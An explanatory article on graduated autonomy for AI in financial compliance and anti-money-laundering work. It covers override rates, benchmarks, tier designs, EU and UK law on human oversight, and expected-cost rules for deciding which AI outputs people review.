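# Graduated autonomy for AI in regulatory compliance: routing findings by severity and interpreting analyst override rates

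## Automated compliance review and the people who check it

Under graduated autonomy, an AI system acts alone on some classes of its output and needs human review on others, and the boundary moves as evidence about the system accumulates. This is attractive in regulatory compliance, the work of keeping a firm within the rules that apply to it, mostly because there is so much to read. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites Thomson Reuters' count of more than 60,000 regulatory events across 190 countries in 2022 as far more than human teams can read. If software can deal with minor matters, people have more time for serious ones.

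Firms need evidence that the software is ready for more autonomy, and they often use the override rate, which is the share of the system's outputs that human reviewers, here called analysts, reject or change. A falling rate may mean that the system is improving, but it could also mean that analysts are checking less closely. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of analysts' daily work.

### A new rule and an old policy

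Compliance work includes comparing new regulation with a firm's internal policies. Guo and colleagues built a system for this, called ComplianceNLP, and published worked examples of its output. One example begins with Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services. The article requires a firm that gives investment advice to find out about the client's knowledge, experience, finances and objectives.

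The system first turns the legal text into a structured record of who must act, what they must do, under what conditions, and whether the wording ("shall") creates a duty, a permission or a recommendation. It follows the cross-references, in this case to three articles of another regulation that set out how to assess whether an investment suits a client. It then searches the bank's own policies for the closest clause and scores the match. The best match, from a policy on taking on new clients, scored 0.52. This was below the cut-off of 0.6, so a language model classified the mismatch and wrote it up.

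The result is a finding, which is an output that flags a possible rule breach or unmet obligation. The analyst sees a short report that labels the problem a partial gap of "major" severity, where severity is how much harm would follow if the problem were real and left alone. According to the report, the policy has the firm collect client information at the start of the relationship but does not require it to reassess the client's knowledge and experience each time it gives advice. The report also cites the provisions, proposes new wording and shows how well a separate checking model could match each sentence to the source text. The analyst confirmed the gap and sent it to the committee that reviews policies.

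A good deal depends on the cut-off. Guo and colleagues give 0.45 as the setting for live use, and at 0.45 a clause scoring 0.52 would have raised no finding at all. (They also describe 0.45 as the setting that catches more gaps, which is hard to square with the rule as they state it.)

In another of their examples, a US rule on disclosing executive pay matched the bank's existing policy at 0.78, and the system labelled the item compliant. This is a cleared item, meaning that the system judged it compliant or harmless and raised no finding. The bank was still running a trial in which people reviewed everything, so an analyst checked the item anyway and agreed with the system. Much of the saving from autonomy comes from no longer having analysts review cleared items.

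Their third example concerns bank liquidity rules, where the system reported a critical gap. The checking model could verify only four of the five sentences in the write-up, because the fifth relied on a long chain of cross-references. The analyst traced the doubtful reference by hand, confirmed the gap and escalated it to the head of treasury within 24 hours. This confirmation and the one on client suitability look identical in a log of decisions, but Guo and colleagues record a check against the source only for the liquidity finding.

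### A money-laundering alert

The other kind of work concerns customers and their money. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to monitor customers continuously to identify and report suspicious transactions, according to the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the act. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners share, describes the usual sequence of steps.

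Suppose a customer deposits $3,000 in cash ten times over 15 days. Each deposit is well below the $10,000 threshold for cash reporting, but the total is $30,000, and splitting up cash to stay under the threshold is a common laundering technique. Monitoring software detects the pattern and raises an alert, which is a finding about a transaction or customer.

The flagged activity may still be innocent. The customer may run a market stall, for example, and FFIEC notes that an inheritance, a gift or the sale of a house can also trigger an alert. So an investigator looks at the account history, what the bank knows about the customer and outside sources, then writes up a conclusion and recommends whether to file a suspicious activity report with the government. The file typically goes to a final decision maker, either one person or a committee. Once a review has concluded that the activity is suspicious,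 the bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

Monitoring software has raised alerts for decades. Language models add research and writing. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) describes the typical exchange. The model receives policy instructions, a list of risk categories and the transaction or document context, and it returns a label, a set of risk factors or a summary for the analyst. Vendors also sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps using other software. The agents in Bretton AI's *AI agents for financial crime compliance* collect evidence from several of a bank's systems and draft a full report for review. The industry calls the first pass over a large volume of alerts level 1, or L1, and the investigation of escalated cases level 2. Bretton AI (2026) presents L1 as suited to automation and level 2 as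 needing an experienced investigator.

An analyst who receives such a draft can accept it, edit it, or reverse it by closing an alert the system marked for escalation or escalating one it marked for closure. Editing or reversing the draft is an override. Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success in the job now depends less on getting information quickly than on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence.

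Some alerts never reach an analyst. In a product update, Bretton AI told customers that fewer of the alerts that need escalation would now be "cleared automatically", and acknowledged that every wrongly cleared alert adds risk.

### Scoring a system on 1,000 items

Two standard measures describe how well a system does this kind of sorting. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 items contain a real problem, and the system raises 120 findings.

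| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises a finding | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| System clears the item | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of findings that are real, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of real problems that the system finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Raising recall tends to lower precision, because a system that flags more usually catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms.

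Accuracy can be misleading when few items are violations. This system is right on 960 items out of 1,000, but a system that cleared every item would be right on 900. The distortion is far worse for money laundering. According to *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), roughly one transaction in a thousand in a standard research dataset is laundering, so a monitor that never raised an alert would be about 99.9% accurate there.

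The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs shown to analysts, and it means little without that denominator. The same system can produce very different rates, even with an analyst who never makes a mistake. If the bank shows this analyst only the 120 findings, the analyst rejects 30 of them, which gives an override rate of 25%. If the bank shows the analyst all 1,000 items, the analyst rejects the same 30 findings and also reverses the 10 bad clearances, for a total of 40 overrides in 1,000, or 4%.

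### Missing answers

Filling in that table requires knowing which 100 items contain a real problem. Researchers call this knowledge ground truth, and compliance departments have very little of it.

The nearest thing to ground truth in money laundering is a criminal conviction. Banks do not have to establish that a crime took place; the FFIEC leaves that to law enforcement. When a reported case does end in a conviction, the bank rarely hears about it promptly, if at all, according to *AMLgentex* (2025), a research project on laundering data. As *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) explains, court-confirmed cases are so rare that developers usually train models to predict which activity a firm will report. These models learn what earlier analysts found suspicious, and nobody has measured well how much that overlaps with crime. Once analysts work from AI drafts, their reports also partly reflect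 what the AI recommended, so those reports are no longer a fully independent check on it.

Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms, because someone has to spend time reviewing a false alarm, while a miss produces no file and no complaint. Even a deliberate decision not to report may go unrecorded, because FinCEN has clarified that the law does not require banks to document one, according to JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*. FFIEC's manual still advises banks to write down their reasons, though it now refers examiners to the newer guidance.

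Misses can nonetheless accumulate until an outside investigation finds them. In October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America for violating money-laundering and sanctions law. The bank had failed to report over $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to the announcement reprinted in *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* presents the case as a warning to banks that do not properly oversee their monitoring technology and have no in-house investigators with real authority.

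Policy gaps are easier to check in one respect, because reviewers can read both the regulation and the policy. Guo and colleagues estimated their system's recall by counting the gaps it missed that the bank's manual process caught. But they concede that the true total is "unknowable", since the software and the people may miss the same gaps.

The usual yardstick is therefore another analyst's opinion, and analysts differ. FFIEC calls the decision to file a report "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether a bank has a sound process for making it, so regulators do not provide correct answers either. Experts agree fairly closely on policy gaps. Guo and colleagues report agreement of 0.81 on their test set, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high by the standards of such work, but in some cases a "wrong"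 output may still just be one on which experts disagree.

### How good current systems are

The most recent public test of AI on alert review is L1 AML Bench, which Bretton AI released in December 2026. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports how 14 leading models did on its 79 first-level alert investigations. To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and produce an accurate record that the bank could defend later. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 43%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (40%), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (37%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (34%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33%). Three percentage points is only two or three cases, so the order at the top should be given little weight. There were 24 cases that no model passed, and the average pass rate on complex cases, those with ten or more counterparties, was 13%.

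Across all the models, decisions matched those of human analysts 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts also met the standards for reasoning and documentation. The override rate therefore depends on what analysts check. An analyst who agreed with the benchmark's answers would reject about 35 of every 100 outputs if they looked only at the decision, and 72 if they also held the written record to the standard.

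The 43% is the share of investigations completed to standard, but Randall's gloss that "at best, AI catches less than half" treats it as recall. The significance of the 65% match depends on the mix of cases. If half of them called for escalation, tossing a coin would match 50%. Bretton AI, which ran the test, also sells AI services to banks. Its *AI-native managed services for AML* advertises a replacement for outsourced review teams at half the price per case. Low scores for general-purpose models suit a company that sells a specialised product, although Bretton also needs its customers to believe that AI can do the work.

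A separate test supports this. O'Donoghue (2026) reports in *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* that Cove Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, tested models from four leading providers on 110 expert-written fraud scenarios. The best model got one in three risk ratings wrong.

Results look better for comparing rules with policies, at least from a system built for that task. On 423 pairs of obligations and policies from one financial institution, ComplianceNLP reached 83% precision and 80% recall on full gaps, the most serious class. It missed about one full gap in five, most often because the regulation implied a duty without stating it. Its developers ran the test, and the task was narrower than investigating an alert.

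For 11 of the 14 models tested on L1 AML Bench, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from misjudging the evidence rather than getting the data wrong. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity. In live use, an analyst who reviews only findings would never see those missed escalations, because they would be among the cleared items.

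## Tiers of autonomy and the human review that law requires

When a firm sets up the system, it chooses whether anyone ever reviews the cleared items. Under graduated autonomy, it makes this choice separately for each tier, a class of outputs that all receive the same degree of human review. The firm decides what the system may do in each tier before a person reviews the output, how to assign outputs to tiers, and what evidence would justify moving the boundaries between tiers. If the boundaries can never move, the arrangement is an ordinary division of labour between people and software.

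### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy in this sense is a permission, which a firm can withhold even from a very capable system. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes five levels for AI in software security, from manual work to work the system does with no human involvement. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the finalist AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws without human help. Ghanem accepts this as real progress but would still have a person approve each test attack on a live system, while letting the same AI attack an isolated copy without approval.

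The limit depends mostly on the action. Ghanem considers how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone could undo it, whether a person would have time to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could manipulate the inputs. Reversibility counts most. The last factor applies directly to money laundering, where the people the system is meant to detect choose their transactions to look innocent.

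A very able system can therefore sit in the tier with the least freedom, and a mediocre one can act alone where its mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, as when it removes duplicate alerts. But the harm a firm should expect from a tier depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on how bad each error is. A tier defined only by type of action would give the same freedom to a system that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time. The system's record must also count, usually as evidence for moving the boundary.

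### Four kinds of human review

"Human review" can mean several things, which catch different errors. For example, the invented system from the previous section raised 120 findings on 1,000 items and cleared 10 items that contained a real problem.

If the firm requires approval before action, it does not act on an output until an analyst agrees. Requiring approval for every output means analysts must read all 1,000 items, but it is the only arrangement that gives a person the chance to stop every error before it does harm.

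With review afterwards, the system acts before an analyst checks its decision. The analyst spends as long on the review as they would beforehand, but the action isn't delayed. This works for a temporary hold on a payment, which the bank can lift, but not for a message that tips off a customer about an investigation, which the bank can't take back.

In exception review, analysts see only what the system or a monitoring rule selects, such as findings or low-confidence outputs. Here they might see the 120 findings but not the 10 bad clearances.

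The last option is to review samples. Suppose the firm fully checks a random 5% of the 880 cleared items, or 44 of them. Each missed problem has a 1 in 20 chance of being in the sample, so the firm has only about a 40% chance of catching at least one of the 10. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch individual problems, but over many batches it lets the firm estimate how often the system misses them, which a review of exceptions cannot do.

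Firms can combine these. At the level Ghanem calls bounded autonomy, an accountable person defines in advance which actions the system may take, a supervisor can stop it in real time, and people audit a sample afterwards. At the level below, where a person approves each action, Ghanem wants reviewers to form their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, which is much stricter than giving an analyst a finished draft to accept or edit.

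### Two tier designs

Two proposals from 2026 each turn these ideas into three tiers. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) covers security teams at financial firms, which watch the firms' systems for attacks. This work overlaps with compliance because the AI agents link each finding to the relevant EU rules and draft notices to regulators. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) covers AI agents that write software for banks and other regulated firms. The two papers number their tiers in opposite directions, with Tier 1 the strictest in Kang, so the table describes the tiers instead of numbering them.

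| | Security operations | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| System acts alone | Reversible tasks, such as looking up, sorting and summarising alerts | Internal tools, with automated tests and monitoring |
| One human sign-off | Medium-impact actions, reversible containment and draft notices to regulators, which an analyst countersigns | Code that affects customers, which a person approves before release |
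| Strictest review | Severe, hard-to-reverse, customer-affecting or legally binding actions, which a named person approves with a written reason | Code for functions that regulators single out, such as credit approval, where a person approves the plan and later the release |

In the security team's worked example, an email that appears to come from a client requests a transfer of €184,000. An agent fetches the email's headers, looks up the sender's domain and checks a profile of the client's usual language. It reports a likely impersonation of medium severity, with a confidence of 0.71, and recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. The system then stops until an analyst countersigns.

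The categories leave a lot of room for judgement. Fatouros and colleagues send the case to the middle tier because of its medium severity and confidence score, and they class both actions as reversible. But holding the payment affects the client if the email is genuine, and the scheme puts customer-affecting actions in its strictest tier, so another reader of the table could reasonably insist on a named approver. The team has also changed what the system may do alone. Its earlier position paper, *CyberAId* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026), let the system block known threats by itself. The later table lists no blocking among the autonomous tasks and requires a countersignature for reversible containment.

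The two designs also differ in how they assign tiers. In the security design, the main AI agent assigns the tier and logs its reasons, so the AI being supervised sets the level of supervision for each finding. Kang prefers fixed rules based on regulatory impact, closeness to customers, reversibility and data sensitivity. Under these rules, a change to money-laundering screening goes to the strictest tier, and a new field in an internal log needs no human approval.

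Kang describes the rules as fail-safe, meaning that a task with an uncertain classification goes to the strictest tier. The published algorithm doesn't always do this. It checks whether code is customer-facing before it checks how confident the classification is, so an uncertain customer-facing change goes to the middle tier without reaching the confidence test. The order of the checks would be easy to fix, but a trial would probably have exposed the error.

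Neither paper reports test results for its design. Fatouros and colleagues wrote an evaluation plan with pass marks, including a score of at least 0.9 for sending scripted cases to the right tier, but had not run it when they published. None of the pass marks measures whether the analyst who countersigns would notice a mistake. The CyberAId paper promises validation in four financial settings, including anti-money-laundering controls at payment firms.

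Kang matches the framework to the Bank of Thailand's rules on AI and estimates that tiered review would keep about 91% of the speed of unsupervised AI coding, but does not report a deployment. The estimate is a weighted average, with 70% of tasks at 98% of full speed, 20% at 85% and 10% at 55%. Kang acknowledges that all of these numbers are assumptions. Ghanem also presents a conceptual framework with no new experiment. None of these designs yet has evidence that it catches more errors than a simpler arrangement would.

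### What a firm gains and loses by leaving work unreviewed

The main argument for tiers is that human attention is limited. The CyberAId paper cites industry surveys in which about two thirds of security teams could not keep pace with their alerts, and most breaches followed alerts that nobody had investigated. Under those conditions, a policy of reviewing everything is only partly carried out. Kang makes the same argument about cost, citing the software company Atlassian, where the cost of human feedback limited the value of coding agents.

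Overload also lowers the quality of review. People who approve a long run of correct outputs tend to check less closely, which is one source of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A firm that removes routine items from review hopes its reviewers will pay closer attention to the rest.

Ghanem goes further and argues that at high volume, auditing a sample catches more errors than approving every action. An audit that checks 1 item in 20 and never makes a mistake directly catches 5% of errors. Analysts who review every action would do worse only if they missed more than 95% of errors. That could happen if they approved actions mechanically, but catching more than 5% should be easy. The claim is more plausible if the firm fixes the cause of each error found in the sample and so prevents many later errors. Ghanem lists the claim among the hypotheses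 still to be tested but elsewhere states it as fact.

The case against tiers is that errors accumulate among the items nobody reviews. The security design lets the system sort alerts alone because sorting is reversible, and Ghanem allows full autonomy for ranking them. In compliance, however, sorting is where problems get missed. Someone can reopen an alert that the system set aside, but nobody will without a reason to. At the error rate in the invented example, a bank that processes 10,000 items a month would wrongly clear 100 real problems a month, or 1,200 a year.

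Another weakness of sorting by severity is that the system often estimates the severity itself. If it mistakes a serious problem for a minor one, it sends the problem to the tier where nobody will correct it. Kang acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that the rules don't protect against classifications that are confident and wrong. Some serious problems are also made up of minor parts, like the split-up cash deposits in the earlier laundering example.

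Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that rigorous monitoring gives a firm knowledge it may have to act on, while minimal monitoring lets it plead ignorance. Firms therefore have an incentive not to sample their autonomous tier, since sampling creates a record of their own failures. That is a reason to make sampling compulsory, yet neither three-tier design requires a random sample of the work its system does alone. Kang relies on monitoring to pick up anomalies, so only exceptions are reviewed. Ghanem does make sampling mandatory for bounded autonomy.

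On balance, tiers look defensible when the firm reviews a sample of findings from the tier it otherwise leaves unreviewed. Without that sample, the firm saves analysts' time but has little chance of learning what errors it misses as a result.

### The EU AI Act

Law and supervisory guidance limit firms' choice of how much human review to have. US bank supervisors deal with this mainly through guidance on model risk, while the European Union and the UK have statutes that address it directly.

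Vendors and researchers most often cite Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which concerns human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of "automation bias" and to disregard, override or reverse an output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and for compliance work nothing in the article requires a person to sign off on each output, so tiers are compatible with it in principle.

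Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including those in financial services. High-risk systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank that installs a system in 2026 and makes no significant change to its design could stay outside Article 14 indefinitely.

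Most compliance tools probably do not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Slides on the Bank of Finland's website list two high-risk uses in finance: judging people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a guide from the law firm William Fry, concludes that anti-money-laundering tools are not ordinarily high-risk either, unless their purpose is also tied to evaluating credit. Software that compares regulations with a bank's policies doesn't evaluate people. A tool that scans employees' messages for misconduct is a harder case, because Annex III of the Act separately lists systems for monitoring workers' behaviour.

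The boundaries of the high-risk category are still unsettled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a "filter" that exempts some systems in the listed areas, but not those that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate someone. The provider assesses its own system, and under the amended Act it must document that assessment and register the system. A money-laundering monitor that also fed into credit decisions would have trouble using this exemption, since it profiles customers by design. The guidelines were still a draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

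For high-risk tools, routine agreement with the AI is not in itself a breach, and the Act sets no minimum override rate. Reed and colleagues list five duties that Article 26 places on the firm using the system: following the developer's instructions, maintaining competent human oversight, ensuring the quality of input data, monitoring and keeping logs, and suspending the system if risks emerge. They expect that some reviewers will eventually rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions, and they hold the firm responsible for preventing this through training and the way it organises the work. A long run of agreement could therefore become evidence that oversight was not competent, but a regulator would need to show more than the agreement itself.

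### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, whether or not a system counts as high-risk. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

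Article 22 applies to only some compliance work. Closing a customer's account can easily be a decision about a person, but finding that a policy lacks a clause is not. Clearing an alert does the customer no harm, so Article 22 gives the bank no reason to have a person review it. The article protects customers against wrongful suspicion, and missed laundering falls under the separate rules that require banks to detect and report it.

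Having a person at the end of the process does not always take a firm outside Article 22, though firms have often assumed it does. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it.

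The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, and this routine agreement with the score was central to the case. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain a score that the bank had not calculated.

SCHUFA passed its score to a different company, so applying the judgment to an analyst who follows an AI within the same firm extends it beyond its facts. Earlier guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities already support that extension. They state that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and give the example of someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the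 decision. Routine agreement can therefore count against the firm under the GDPR, because it suggests that the decision was automated.

Organizations also cannot avoid responsibility by blaming an automated system. Reed and colleagues describe how a scoring system used by the Dutch tax authority marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defense and held that responsibility comes with deploying such a system and using its output.

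These rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) appeared. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation is more specific. From July 2027 it will let firms use AI to reach decisions about customers, but will require "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer. This will probably matter more to European banks than Article 14, since it applies to anti-money-laundering work whether or not the tool is high-risk.

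### The UK test for meaningful involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act also relaxes the old restriction by letting firms fully automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, provided that they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards therefore usually apply when human review is only token, but a firm that believed a person was deciding may not have put them in place.

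The statute doesn't specify what "meaningful" requires. The fullest account is in AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO wrote it for the old Article 22 and put it under review when the 2025 Act passed. Under this guidance, reviewers must actively check the AI's recommendation, have the authority and competence to override it, and weigh other relevant factors as well as the AI's output.

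The ICO's guidance addresses routine agreement most directly. It tells firms to analyse how often, and why, their reviewers accept or reject the system's output. If reviewers routinely agree and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A firm whose analysts agree 98% of the time because the system is right 98% of the time is not at risk under this test, provided it can show that they genuinely assessed the output.

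More bluntly, Ghanem proposes that a reviewer who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. This inference is sound only if the reviewer has checked enough outputs. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, an analyst who carefully checks 50 outputs has about a 60% chance of encountering no errors.

The ICO's approach is hard to reconcile with using the override rate to justify more autonomy. Under Kang's rules, a rejection rate below 5% is one of the conditions for moving a type of task to lighter review. The ICO would treat a rate that low as a reason to ask what the reviewers had been doing.

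## Deciding which findings a person reviews

A 5% rejection rate matters much more if each mistake costs the firm $50,000 than if each costs $50, so before a firm reduces review of some type of output, it needs to estimate what that review is worth. Firms can sort findings by severity as a shortcut, but a severity label tends to combine four quantities that don't always rise and fall together: the harm if the system is wrong, the probability that it is wrong, how easily someone could undo the mistake, and the chance that a reviewer would notice it.

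### Four quantities behind a severity label

Severity measures the harm from the problem itself, and the harm from a wrong output can be quite different. Suppose the system reports a critical gap in a bank's liquidity policy. If the gap is real, the bank loses nothing by accepting the finding, however severe the gap is. If the gap is imaginary, the bank wastes some drafting time. The large loss comes when the system clears a policy that really does have the gap. (False alarms cost more when they concern customers, because the bank may close an innocent person's account.)

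Critical findings are not consistently more or less likely to be wrong than minor ones. A critical finding is almost certainly right if, for example, a policy plainly omits a duty that the regulation spells out, while a minor finding can be little better than a guess.

Ghanem keeps reversibility separate from consequence because it "converts an error into a cost". In a calculation, the loss can include the harm done before someone undoes the mistake and the cost of undoing it. A wrongful hold on a payment may do little harm if the bank lifts it within the hour and a great deal if it lasts a month. The loss therefore depends on how soon someone notices the mistake, and if nobody reviews the output, that may never happen.

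A reviewer's chance of noticing an error depends on what has to be checked. An analyst can compare a quoted figure with its source in a minute, but may have to redo much of an investigation to check a judgement that a customer's business explains its cash deposits. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking may limit deployment more than the frequency of errors does. On this view, a tool that extracts data from forms can pay for itself even if people check every output, but a tool for judgement-heavy work cannot, because checking a decision costs nearly as much as making it. The paper advises buyers to ask vendors whether a system can detect its own errors and whether its citations are traceable, instead of asking how accurate it is.

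### The expected-cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *L* the loss if the error goes uncorrected, *d* the chance that an analyst who reviews the output catches the error, and *c* the cost of the review.

If the firm accepts the output without review, its expected loss is *pL*. If an analyst reviews it, the firm pays *c* and still suffers the loss when the analyst misses the error, so the expected total is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Subtracting one from the other, review is worth paying for when

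*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent condition for data that software reads from financial documents. Review is worthwhile when the probability that a field is correct is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the probability that the field is still wrong after review. Setting *r* to *p*(1 − *d*) gives the rule above. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every field, because the threshold depends on the loss, the cost of review and the skill of the reviewer.

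Here is an example with invented numbers. A review costs $40 and catches 80% of errors.

| Output | Chance of error | Loss if the error stands | Value of reviewing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor finding, reliable type | 1% | $2,000 | $16 |
| Minor finding, unreliable type | 10% | $2,000 | $160 |
| Cleared item | 0.5% | $50,000 | $200 |

Routing by severity treats the two minor findings alike, although reviewing one loses money and reviewing the other returns four times its cost. The cleared item is the most valuable of the three to review, but severity routing skips it because the system raised no finding to rate.

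The break-even error rate is *c*/(*dL*), which is 2.5% for a $2,000 loss and 0.1% for a $50,000 loss. At these costs, review never saves money when the loss is $50 or less, even if the system is always wrong.

The loss is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate, since it may include a small chance of a very large fine, but a rough guess can be enough. Reviewing the cleared item would still break even if the true loss were $10,000 rather than $50,000. The conclusion is about equally sensitive to the catch rate. If hurried analysts catch only 10% of errors, reviewing the cleared item is worth $25, and the firm would do better to give them more time or drop the review.

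Analysts also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly change 1% of correct outputs and each such change costs $2,000. These errors lower the average value of a review by about $20, which is more than the $16 gained by checking a reliable minor finding, even before counting the analysts' pay. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes reviewer error in its rule for sending cases to people. It shows that when a person's answer replaces the model's, accuracy rises only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases. A bank that sends its hardest alerts to analysts can't assume from their overall record that they are more accurate than the model on those alerts.

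A related problem with the 80% is that the rule depends on the reviewer's chance of catching the errors this system makes, which may be lower than the chance of catching errors in general. Ghanem explains this with a result from research on software failures. If the system and the reviewer find the same items difficult, more errors escape than their separate error rates would suggest.

For example, suppose half of all items are easy and half are hard. The system is wrong on 1% of easy items and 9% of hard ones, and the analyst would miss 10% of errors on easy items and 50% on hard ones. Then 2.3% of all outputs are wrong and get past the analyst. Multiplying the average error rate (5%) by the average miss rate (30%) gives only 1.5%, because it ignores that most of the errors are on hard items, where the analyst misses more. The analyst catches 54% of the system's errors, not the 70% that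 the average miss rate implies.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The idea that a machine should hand off uncertain cases is much older than language models. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Such a system can decline to answer, which researchers call the reject option. An error carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer carries none, and declining carries a penalty *c* between 0 and 1. If the system's best answer has probability *m* of being right, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *m*, so the system should decline whenever 1 − *m* is at least *c*.

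*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for yes-or-no decisions. If declining carries a loss of 0.2, the system says yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, says no when it is below 0.2, and hands everything in between to a reviewer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version where the loss from declining varies from case to case. Chow's rule is the expected-cost rule with a perfect reviewer and the loss from an error fixed at 1.

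Chow's rule also assumes that the system's confidence scores are true probabilities. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that the rule is not appropriate when the scores are estimates, as they nearly always are in practice. They prefer to set the cut-off from the system's error rates on labelled cases, which requires ground truth that compliance departments mostly lack. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out that a system may estimate fairly accurately how likely each word it reads is to be right, but not how likely it is to have read the whole document correctly.

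Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for handing a case to a person. The case may be ambiguous, so that the evidence supports more than one answer, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. The second reason matters a good deal for money laundering, because launderers have an incentive to try new schemes. A system can be confident but wrong about a new scheme, so it isn't safe to use low confidence as the only trigger for review.

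Chow's rule depends only on the machine's confidence. In 2018 Madras and colleagues argued that a system should also consider how accurate the person is, an approach they called learning to defer. In its simplest form, the system estimates how likely it and the person each are to be right, and the case goes to whichever is more likely. If the model is 70% sure about an alert and the analyst gets such alerts right 60% of the time, the model keeps it.

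*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) applies this to fraud alerts at a bank with a limited team. Without a limit on workload, such a system would send everything to the best analyst. The method trains one model to estimate the chance that an account application is fraudulent, and another to estimate each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then assigns each batch of alerts to minimize the expected cost of errors, given how many cases each analyst can take.

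The researchers tested their method on a public dataset of one million synthetic applications modelled on real ones, about 1.1% of them fraudulent, with nine simulated analysts. In their central scenario, a missed fraud cost about 17 times as much as a false alarm. With the smaller of the two alert volumes they tried, the cost of errors per 100 alerts was 4.6 when the model decided alone, 4.0 when alerts were assigned at random, and 3.4 with their method. Across six scenarios, they report an average cost reduction of 8.4%, roughly their margin over an earlier learning-to-defer method.

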